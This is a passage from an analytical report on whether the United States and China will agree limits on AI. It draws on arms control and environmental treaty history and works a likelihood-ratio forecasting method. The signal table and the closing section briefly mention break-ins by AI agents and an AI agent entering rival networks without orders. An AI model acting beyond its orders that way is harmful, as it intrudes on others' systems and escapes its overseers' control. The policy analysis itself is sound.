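- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long a model with published weights takes to match an earlier closed model. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and an American open model from Amazon was 177 days behind.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that lag for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on hacking skills.
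- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

A percentage gap is hard to compare with a delay, because a few points near the top of a test may represent months of work. The first two estimates also compare open models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. The gap also varies by skill. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how well Moonshot's model and others could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the best American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals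 in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Moonshot released a much stronger successor three months later, so such comparisons can go out of date quickly.

American policy on chip exports has both tightened and loosened this year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, relaxed its review of some chip sales in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to China. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

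BIS tightened the rules in November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Chips going to American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter or another party transferring them files reports.

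The timing resembles Nixon's combination of negotiating and building. The Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and it came into force on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that same day, and Bessent announced their understanding on military AI the next day. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI talks with China.

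Trump seems to accept that chip policy affects the wider relationship with China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that he suggested the commerce secretary may have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. But Washington has kept export controls out of the AI talks. Nixon was willing to negotiate over missile defence, the concession Moscow most wanted. If American negotiators offer no change in chip controls, they have less to trade for limits on AI.

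### Whether a leader can agree while ahead

The United States has signed arms limits while it was ahead. At the time of the 1963 test ban, it had more than three times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. Cameron describes McNamara assuring the Senate that the ban might increase the American lead, because the United States was better at the underground tests it still allowed. In 1972 the United States limited missile defences while its technology was more advanced than the Soviet Union's. In 1922 it accepted equality in battleship tonnage with Britain, and a ratio of five to three with Japan, although its building programme would have given it the world's largest fleet. Japan left that treaty system at the end of 1936, so a country may accept an unequal limit and later abandon it.

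In these cases the leader either expected to keep its advantage under the treaty or had begun to doubt that the advantage was worth the money. Its rivals refused limits that would have kept them behind, as the Soviet Union did with the American plan for atomic energy in 1946 and the freeze in 1964.

A freeze on computing capacity at present levels would repeat the mistake of 1964, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse it. An equal ceiling on training runs would restrict American companies first, since they have the most computing power. Washington is unlikely to accept one while Trump wants to protect the American lead. It might accept one if it came to doubt the value of going faster, as Congress doubted missile defence in 1969, or to fear stronger models more than Chinese competition.

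Waiting for parity is poor advice, partly because nobody can say when it will arrive. Parity in chip production is well beyond 2028, while some Chinese officials could argue that parity in model performance has nearly arrived. American planners could project Soviet silo numbers a year or more ahead because silos take so long to build. Gaps between models are harder to predict because a single release can close or reopen them, and companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Lamberth and Scharre give another reason not to wait, which is that governments have sometimes found it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces relied on it, as with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. By the time American and Chinese companies are level, both militaries will have built AI much further into their plans.

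## How often the same signals led nowhere

At least eight failed negotiations since 1946 looked promising for years and showed the same signals as the successful ones. They include the 1958 conference on surprise attack and the proposed ban on fissile material.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission. By March American officials had a plan for it, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Under the plan, an international authority would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and license and inspect the remaining national facilities. According to the historical paper excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, so radical an idea won support because scientists backed it, people expected any future major war to be atomic, and the last war had discredited ordinary politics.

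The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June. He added that no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and discuss controls separately.

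That September a committee of scientists from the commission's members, including the Soviet Union, unanimously found no scientific reason to think effective control was technically impossible. An observer could therefore point to a joint expert finding, a dedicated forum and a detailed plan. But the United States had exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In December ten members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and in 1948 the commission reported an impasse.

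The scientists' answer did not remove the main obstacle. Baruch's sequence would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build a bomb, and Soviet engineers were already working on their own, which they tested in August 1949.

### Two sets of talks under President Carter

The American, British and Soviet governments opened talks on a complete nuclear test ban in October 1977. They already had the 1963 treaty, and the two superpowers had signed limits on the size of underground explosions in 1974 and 1976. Seismologists from both sides were working together in the expert group in Geneva. Moscow also made early concessions. In November 1977 Brezhnev offered to halt nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals, as part of a ban. Soviet negotiators later accepted a procedure for requesting inspections and ten tamper-resistant seismic stations on their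 territory, compared with the three Khrushchev had offered.

The United States made the main retreat, first seeking a permanent ban, then cutting its proposal to five years and later three. The directors of its weapons laboratories told Carter in June 1978 that they could not vouch for the arsenal indefinitely without testing. The Soviet Union asked for ten seismic stations on British territory, including distant dependencies, and Britain offered one. Carter also wanted the Senate to approve the SALT II treaty before it considered a test ban. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended hopes for either. The test ban talks stopped in November 1980, and Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume them.

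The talks on anti-satellite weapons were shorter. American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, then in Bern and Vienna in the first half of 1979. The Soviet Union had a working interceptor, a satellite that approached its target and exploded, while the United States was developing a new weapon. Soviet negotiators argued that the American Space Shuttle could also attack satellites, and wanted to keep a right to act against satellites that committed hostile acts. American officials doubted they could verify that a few small interceptors had been destroyed. The delegations came closest to agreeing on a promise not to attack each other's satellites, but they never held a fourth round.

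The Soviet Union's pause in interceptor testing during the talks looks like a signal in hindsight. It ran no tests between May 1978 and April 1980, but did not announce a pause at the time. Outsiders who tracked Soviet launches could see that the tests had stopped, but not whether Moscow intended this as a signal.

### Verifying the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 convention had no inspections, and by 1991 its members had good reason to want them. At a review conference that September, they asked government experts to study possible methods. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993, assessed 21 measures, ranging from declarations to visits, and reported that combinations of them could strengthen the treaty. In 1994 the members assigned a new group in Geneva to draft a binding instrument. Several governments held practice visits to laboratories and vaccine plants. By March 2001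 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete compromise text of about 210 pages.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said no redrafting would make it acceptable. It objected that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would put American defence research and drug companies' secrets at risk. This is close to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and an inspector would have to learn a great deal to tell which it had been used for. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, attribute the failure to a lack of political will among the major powers, and observe that the same powers now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that doesn't want inspections will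 tend to find the available ones inadequate.

This is the strongest case against relying on precursor signals. It had a treaty to build on, followed over ten years by an expert report, a standing group, practice visits and finally a full draft. Very little in the public record of 1999 would have distinguished it from the chemical weapons talks of 1989.

### The forest convention sought for 1992

In July 1990 the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies, meeting in Houston, called for a global agreement on forests by 1992. The UN conference on environment and development was held that year in Rio de Janeiro. Governments signed conventions there on climate and biological diversity, but adopted only a "non-legally binding" statement of principles on forests.

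Malaysia and India led the opposition. They regarded forests as a national resource, like minerals, and asked why poor countries should stop clearing land when Europe had cleared its own long before. They argued that rich countries should pay if they wanted forests left standing. The industrial countries offered little money, and by 1991 the officials preparing the conference had given up on a binding text. Later attempts produced a permanent UN forum on forests in 2000 and another non-binding instrument in 2007.

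Rio allows an unusually fair comparison because the same conference produced two conventions and failed to produce a third, on forests. The forest effort had no obvious disadvantage in science or institutions. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had measured tropical forest loss for more than a decade, and producers and importers of tropical timber had signed a trade agreement in 1983 that also mentioned conservation. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has argued that governments respond more to evidence that a problem causes harm across borders than to evidence that it is large. Forests were clearly shrinking, but governments such as Malaysia's or Canada's had no clear estimate of what they would lose from felling in other countries.

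*International Nonregimes*, by Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, argues that scholars should study subjects with no treaty, including forests, short-range nuclear weapons, small arms and information privacy. Dimitrov also complained in *Science and International Policy* (2006) that his field's literature on cooperation describes how governments made policy and ignores the subjects on which they made none.

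### Plastics since 2022

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. Like the Vienna resolution on CFCs, the mandate set a subject, a drafting committee run by UNEP and a target date, the end of 2024. Governments met in Busan, South Korea, but missed that deadline. Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution* (2026) reports that the next session, in Geneva, collapsed in August 2025 after oil-producing countries objected to the proposed terms.

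The main dispute is whether to limit how much plastic the world makes. About 100 countries want the treaty to address rising production, and the European Union will not accept a text that deals only with waste. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Julio Cordano, was optimistic about a deal on 1 October. That deal might not limit production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press story of 5 December, reports that his latest paper for the negotiators has a new article on the treaty's scope, with optional wording that would exclude production altogether, or only the level of production. Other optional wording would let a country take whatever measures it considers necessary for its national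 security.

The heads of delegation are to discuss the paper in the coming week, and formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. The campaign group Ocean Conservancy expects the delegation heads to meet again in January and thinks the paper will probably be the text under negotiation in Nairobi (*A Gut Punch*). Cordano says that the paper is only a guide and that the remaining differences can be resolved. A treaty on waste and reuse in 2027 is quite possible. One that caps production and includes the United States is much less likely, because the United States is the government most opposed to the central limit and said so well before the final session, as it did with the Kyoto Protocol, which it never ratified.

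### Coding sixteen efforts

Comparing these six efforts and the two described earlier with eight concluded agreements lets us estimate likelihood ratios. The coding is this report's own, and nobody has checked it independently. An effort counts as a success if the governments signed a binding text, or an operational one like the hotline memorandum. It counts as a failure if the talks broke off, never properly began, or missed their own deadline with nothing signed. The test ban talks of 1977–80 therefore count as a failure despite the test ban of 1996, which came from a new mandate in a different forum.

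Each signal scores 1 if it was publicly visible before signature or before the effort stalled, and 0 if it was not. The rules are:

- **Scientific exchange:** experts from the opposing sides met or worked together on the subject, officially or not.
- **Unilateral restraint:** a leading government had publicly announced that it was stopping or cutting the activity in question, without a treaty obligation to do so.
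- **Earlier partial agreement:** the main parties had signed an agreement on part of the subject before formal talks on the new text opened.
- **Agency or forum:** a standing international body, or a specialised agency in one of the leading governments, already dealt with the subject.
- **Tested verification:** the method meant to check the agreement had already worked, or been rehearsed, on real sites or activities of the same kind.

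| Effort | Scientific exchange | Unilateral restraint | Earlier partial agreement | Agency or forum | Tested verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concluded** | | | | | | |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hotline, 1963 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| SALT I with ABM, 1972 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
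| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Failed** | | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Surprise-attack conference, 1958 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test ban talks, 1977–80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
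| Forest convention, 1990–92 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Biological verification protocol, 1991–2001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fissile material ban, since 1995 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Plastics treaty, since 2022 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The chemical weapons talks score for restraint because Gorbachev announced in April 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making such weapons. The fissile material ban scores because the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all declared an end to production for weapons by 1996, and the plastics treaty scores because the European Union banned items such as plastic cutlery and straws in 2019. The earlier agreements counted include the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons; SALT I, which partly limited anti-satellite attacks by protecting the satellites used to verify it; and rules on pollution from ships,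 which banned dumping plastic at sea. The fissile material ban scores for tested verification because the IAEA's inspectors have long accounted for the same materials in civilian plants.

The eight successes have 24 signals in total, and so do the eight failures. An observer who only counted signals would have rated the plastics treaty's chances of success well above those of the Antarctic Treaty and the hotline.

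Each likelihood ratio is the share of successes that showed a signal (the hit rate) divided by the share of failures that showed it (the false-alarm rate).

| Signal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific exchange | 7/8 (88%) | 7/8 (88%) | 1.0 |
| Unilateral restraint | 4/8 (50%) | 2/8 (25%) | 2.0 |
| Earlier partial agreement | 3/8 (38%) | 5/8 (63%) | 0.6 |
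| Agency or forum | 7/8 (88%) | 7/8 (88%) | 1.0 |
| Tested verification | 3/8 (38%) | 3/8 (38%) | 1.0 |

Three of the five signals do not distinguish the two groups. Exchange and standing bodies appeared in almost every case, so they did not help predict the outcome. Tested verification was less common but just as evenly split between the groups. It removes only one obstacle, and the efforts of 1980 and 2001 faced others.

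Earlier partial agreements were more common before failures than before successes. Diplomats who favour step-by-step treaties would expect the opposite. One reason could be that the first agreement settles the easy part of a problem and leaves the hard part, as the 1963 treaty did by leaving out underground tests. Timing could also explain the pattern. All five failures with an earlier agreement began in 1977 or later, when there were more treaties to build on, while three of the eight successes were signed by 1963. Sixteen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

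Restraint is the only signal with a ratio above 1, but a split at least as favourable as four against two would occur about three times in ten even if restraint were unrelated to the outcome.

### What one case does to a ratio

With only eight cases on each side, the ratio is also very sensitive to how the cases are coded. Each of these results for unilateral restraint comes from changing one coding decision in a way that a reasonable person could defend.

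| Change | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2.0 |
| Count the unannounced Soviet pause in anti-satellite tests | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1.3 |
| Ignore the Soviet halt to chemical weapons production, which outsiders could not check | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1.5 |
| Ignore the EU's plastics rules, which cover products and not total production | 4/8 | 1/8 | 4.0 |
| Governments sign a plastics treaty in 2027 | 5/9 | 1/7 | 3.9 |

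If the starting chance of an agreement is one in ten, a ratio of 1.3 raises it to about 13 percent and a ratio of 4 raises it to about 31 percent. The last row depends on whether delegates in Nairobi sign an agreement in March, not on a disputed judgement about the past. If they do sign, the measured value of the signal will nearly double.

The other ratios change too. The Antarctic Treaty bans nuclear explosions on that continent, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it four years before the Limited Test Ban. The rule excludes it because formal test ban talks had already opened by then. If it counted, the ratio for earlier partial agreements would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, still below 1.

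The choice of failures probably matters more than any single entry. Historians remember failed efforts that went a long way, and an effort usually goes a long way by acquiring experts, a forum and some earlier agreement. Many other proposals die within weeks. If the list also included eight of these, with no signals at all, every false-alarm rate would halve and every ratio would double, so exchange, forums and tested verification would each score 2. That is a modest gain in information. The signals help to tell a serious effort from an idle proposal, but an observer can usually do that by checking whether talks have begun. They are much less useful for predicting which efforts that have reached talks will end in a treaty.

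### What larger datasets add

The sample is small, but researchers have built several larger ones. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a database of arms control agreements since 1817, first released in June 2024 and extended a year later, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students spent two days using the database to look for lessons for AI.

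Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by how compliance is checked. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Most agreements with independent verification date from the late twentieth century, with 17 signed in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The team concludes that verification requires rivals to trust each other at a moment when both feel vulnerable, and that this moment has passed.

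The count is useful, but a list of treaties is not enough to establish the explanation. Testing it would require knowing how many verified agreements governments attempted in each decade. The zero for the 2000s leaves out the biological weapons protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001 after ten years of work. The database shows the same zero for a decade with no attempts as for one with several failed attempts, although the two would suggest different things about what governments wanted.

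*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) compares the 128 agreements by the share of signatories that had not ratified. That share did not differ significantly with the number of verification mechanisms, procedures for handling disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral. If anything, it was slightly lower for treaties with more demanding checks. The team suspects that domestic politics explains most of the gap between signature and ratification, but bases this on other literature and individual cases, not on the data. The comparison cannot show whether demanding checks stop governments from signing at all, since a treaty that failed for that reason would not be among the 128.

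Environmental agreements are far more numerous. The University of Oregon's *International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database Project*, now at Université Laval in Quebec, lists more than 1,100 multilateral agreements and 1,500 bilateral ones, including treaties that never entered into force. But its *Definitions* limit it to signed agreements intended to be binding. This excludes declarations and other soft law, such as the forest principles of 1992, and would also exclude a plastics treaty that nobody signed.

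The environmental database can still supply part of what is missing for one signal, the signing of a framework convention. It groups legally related agreements into "lineages" and numbers each convention, protocol and amendment in order. A researcher could take every framework convention and count how many acquired a protocol with binding limits within ten or fifteen years. The database includes the frameworks that never did, like the one on desertification, because governments signed them. The share that did would estimate the chance of a protocol once a framework exists, which is close to what a forecaster wants to know. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require data on efforts that had no framework.

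Two collections try to include failures. The catalogue entry for *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (Kreps) describes a dataset of every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with signature dates for those that were signed. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) covers 43 cases from negotiations between 1945 and 2010, including the Baruch Plan, the surprise-attack conference and the anti-satellite talks. All of them involved the United States. Student researchers coded each side's goals, its doubts about the other's weapons and sincerity, and changes of leader or delegation during the talks.

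Nelson's main conclusion is that modest goals let negotiators agree faster, but the agreements don't last as long. This points to a weakness of counting signatures, since the quickest successes may be the least durable. The dissertation also reviews an earlier study in which Daniel Druckman compared 23 international negotiations and found that outside events had more influence on whether governments agreed than support from their own bureaucracies did. That fits the ratio of 1.0 for agencies and forums, although only three of Druckman's cases concerned arms control.

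Even in a dataset that includes failures, the results depend on where one effort is taken to end and the next to begin. Nelson counts the Reagan–Gorbachev summit at Reykjavik in October 1986 as a failed negotiation. Fourteen months later the same two leaders signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a separate and successful case, using ideas they had discussed in Reykjavik. If the two were counted as one effort, the summit would be an encouraging signal before a success instead of a false alarm. Cluster munitions raise the same difficulty. Governments failed to agree a ban in the Geneva forum on conventional weapons, so in 2007 a group of them began again outside it, with a two-year deadline and no veto. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the resulting treaty, which do not include the United States, Russia or China.

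Nelson also notes that, ideally, a second round of coding would have checked whether different people reach the same answers. The Uppsala centre says it is now developing data on negotiations as well as agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*). If those data include failed talks, with dates for what was visible at each stage, two teams could code the same signals separately and compare their ratios.

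## Which signals are worth tracking for AI

In the comparison of sixteen efforts, weak and strong signals scored the same. One expert meeting counted as much as a joint report, which is probably partly why scientific exchange appeared equally often before treaties and before failures. A forecaster following AI can be stricter by deciding in advance which event will count, where to look for it and how far it should move the estimate.

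### Deciding what counts

The incident channel between the United States and China shows why an announcement is a poor threshold. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Eight days after the White House announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the alert system as something Washington planned to propose.

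A better threshold is an alert that one government sends to the other. Such an alert requires an incident, so published procedures would be a useful earlier sign. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary from October, lists what the procedures would have to settle: which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Procedures that settled all but the last of these would be about as specific as the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

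The understanding on military AI, which the public knows from Bessent's television interview, needs a stricter test too. Xinhua reported that Xi called at the Shenzhen meeting for AI to always remain under human control, but its account does not mention military decisions. The understanding should count as a signal only when both governments publish the same commitment.

| Signal | Counts when | Where to look | Early December 2026 |
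|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal by an objector | Washington or Beijing drops a public objection that blocks limits | Speeches, both governments' summit accounts | Trump repeated his objection in November |
| Matching drafts | Both publish the same wording for a limit | White House and Chinese State Council websites, UN documents | None; the September texts only promise talks |
| Dated mandate | Both agree to negotiate binding rules on a named subject by a set year | Summit statements, UN documents | None |
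| Government restraint | A government stops an AI activity it values, and others can check | Official announcements, budgets | None |
| Inspection across the border | Officials test a verification method at a data centre in the other country | Joint announcements | None known |
| Cross-border accident | Serious harm in several countries, with an agreed cause | UN scientific panel, company incident reports | Break-ins by AI agents, but no harm on that scale |
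| Power to enforce limits | Congress lets the government cap models or the computing behind them | Congress's public record of bills | Bills and a draft |
| Incident channel | One government sends the other an alert | Official statements, press reports | Announced, without published procedures |
| Joint expert text | Specialists named by both governments publish agreed definitions or tests | Government and laboratory websites | None |
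| Military AI commitment | Both publish the same commitment | Both governments' summit accounts | One side's account on television |
| Full-time negotiator | A government appoints a head of delegation for AI, with technical staff | Appointment notices | Bessent, alongside his other duties |

### How much weight each signal deserves

The weights below are judgements. An event with a high weight should more than double the odds of an agreement, one with a medium weight should raise them by 25% to 100%, and one with a low weight should barely change them.

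| Signal | Lead time before signature | Main way it misleads | Weight and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal by an objector | 34 days (test ban) to 5 years 5 months (chemical weapons) | The other side may retreat meanwhile, as Washington did in 1978 | High: it removes the obstacle itself |
| Matching drafts | 8 to 21 months | Other countries may still object | High: a treaty followed in four cases out of five |
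| Dated mandate | 30 and 32 months | Governments can miss the date, as they did on plastics | Medium: two protocols against one missed date |
| Government restraint | 56 days to 9 years 6 months | The government may be giving up something it doesn't want | Medium: the only ratio above 1, from few cases |
| Inspection across the border | 21 months to 5 years 3 months | Checks can work while politics fails | Medium: hard to stage without real cooperation |
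| Cross-border accident | 5 to 8 months | Most accidents lead only to national rules | Medium: fast, but only if a draft exists |
| Power to enforce limits | No good precedent | Governments regulate for domestic reasons | Medium: Washington could not keep some promises without it |
| Incident channel | 46 days to almost 9 years | Rivals also improve emergency lines when relations are bad | Low: it requires no limits |
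| Joint expert text | About 1 to 5 years | Experts can agree while governments don't, as in 1946 | Low: better at predicting contents than timing |
| Military AI commitment | 30 months to 47 years for earlier partial agreements | It may settle only the easy part | Low: partial agreements were more common before failures |
| Full-time negotiator | Three weeks for Harriman in 1963 | Someone else may be doing the real bargaining | Low: agencies and forums did not separate the groups |

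The low weight given to partial agreements is open to dispute. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control agreements build on earlier ones, and that the campaign against landmines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible. But their examples are agreements that succeeded, so they cannot show how often a first agreement led to no further ones.

The sixteen-case comparison did not cover reversals by an objector, so their high weight rests on individual histories. Moscow's concessions in the 1977 test ban talks produced no treaty while Washington was retreating. A reversal is worth most when it comes from the government holding up a treaty and concerns the main point in dispute.

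For AI, the clearest objections come from Washington. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. The agenda Bessent set out nine days earlier contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump's objection to global rules leaves room for a deal with Beijing alone.

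An American offer to negotiate over chip exports would also be a reversal, but its significance would depend on which chips it covered. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 while China builds its own chips. Easier access to a chip that Beijing no longer wants would be a small concession and gain Washington little in return. The equivalent Chinese step would be to accept foreign inspectors in data centres.

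The agenda for the talks could change before any of this happens. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If that item appeared on an official agenda, the talks would have moved from exchanging views to discussing duties, but they would still fall short of the threshold for a mandate.

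### One update, worked in full

Suppose a forecaster starts with an illustrative 10 percent chance that the United States and China will reach a binding agreement on AI within five years, then sees a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2.

The ratio applies to odds, so the forecaster first converts the probability:

$$\frac{0.10}{1 - 0.10} = \frac{1}{9}$$

Multiplying by the ratio gives the new odds:

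$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2 = \frac{2}{9}$$

Converting back to a probability gives

$$\frac{2/9}{1 + 2/9} = \frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%$$

A common mistake is to double the probability instead of the odds, which gives 20 percent. The error is small here but grows with the starting figure. At 60 percent, doubling the probability would give an impossible 120 percent, when the correct answer is 75 percent.

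The starting probability matters as much as the signal. If a signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, a forecaster who starts at 2 percent ends at about 4 percent, and one who starts at 30 percent ends at about 46 percent. Two people can agree on the strength of a signal and still disagree widely about the chance of a treaty.

Forecasts should also fall when an expected event doesn't happen. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round of AI talks, and by 5 December neither government had publicly confirmed a separate session. Suppose, for illustration, that governments heading for an agreement miss such a date 30 percent of the time and other governments miss it 50 percent of the time. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which would lower the 18 percent forecast to about 12 percent. The adjustment should be smaller in practice, because officials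 may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit.

### Why signals from one summit count once

The September summit produced an AI dialogue, an incident channel and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. All three probably came from one decision by two leaders to improve relations, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent signals would be a serious error. If each had a ratio of 2, this would raise the illustrative probability from 10 percent to 47 percent.

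In a hypothetical set of 1,000 efforts, 100 end in an agreement. An incident channel appears in 80 of the 100 successes and in 360 of the 900 failures. The chance of success among efforts with a channel is therefore 80 out of 440, or 18 percent.

If dialogues were independent of channels and had the same ratio of 2, a dialogue would appear in 64 of the 80 successes with a channel and in 144 of the 360 failures. Seeing both would raise the chance of success to 64 out of 208, or 31 percent. But leaders who agree to a channel at a summit nearly always agree to a dialogue as well. If a dialogue appears in 76 of the 80 successes and in 324 of the 360 failures, the chance of success is 76 out of 400, or 19 percent, which is one percentage point higher than with a channel alone.

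A new signal is informative to the extent that it would surprise someone who already knew about the earlier ones. The AI dialogue was not very surprising to anyone following the trade talks, because the two governments held their first AI session as part of those talks. The simplest safe practice is to group signals that share a cause and count only the strongest in each group.

Signals with a shared cause can also disappear together. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that new American curbs on chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations. Within a few weeks, a tariff dispute might end the dialogue, stall the channel and delay the military memorandum. A forecaster should count those three setbacks as one piece of bad news.

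A law from Congress that allowed limits on AI developers would be a more independent signal, because it would not depend on Trump and Xi getting along. Working verification tools would also add separate information, unless they were funded because of the same thaw in US-China relations.

### Whether nuclear and ozone history applies to AI

Some specialists think that forecasts of this kind start from the wrong history. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara 2024), written for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes the dispute and cites Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, who argued in 2023 that the nuclear model of governance would not work for AI. The journalist Dylan Matthews also questioned the comparison that year. Critics fear that governments will borrow unsuitable policies and neglect the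 new ones that AI needs.

Governments built nuclear weapons and keep them under guard, whereas private companies develop AI, and the American military now depends heavily on civilian innovation. McNamara adds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were, which could distort their advice. This difference is real but easy to overstate, because nuclear scientists also had institutions to protect, as the directors of the American weapons laboratories showed when they argued against a complete test ban in 1978.

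Private companies develop AI, and they also made CFCs and the ingredients of chemical weapons, so the treaties on those are closer analogues for AI than missile treaties are. Governments reached both treaties after the main companies had accepted limits. But many officials now believe that leading the world in AI will decide America's future, and the American government did not believe that about refrigerants.

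AI also has too many uses to ban. Lamberth and Scharre compare it with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and write that prohibiting all of it would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". But they point out that governments did regulate the weapons of the industrial age. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and bombs dropped from aircraft. These agreements restricted particular weapons or uses, not chemistry or engines in general. By this argument, a forecaster should expect limits on specific uses of AI long before any limit on AI in general.

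Rules can also become outdated when a technology changes quickly. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany was technically within the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The negotiators of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by defining the weapons by their purpose, so the ban covers lasers specifically designed to blind people, whatever their power.

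Rules based on purpose suit AI weapons better than general AI models, because a model may do things that nobody designed it to do. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states find it hard to keep rules they can break by accident. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and restraint on bombing cities collapsed. An agreement to keep AI systems out of rivals' networks would run the same risk, because an AI agent might enter one without orders.

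Finally, countries could count each other's missile silos in satellite images, but they can't count AI software that way. Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, rules on features that outsiders can observe, and limits on computing hardware as substitutes.

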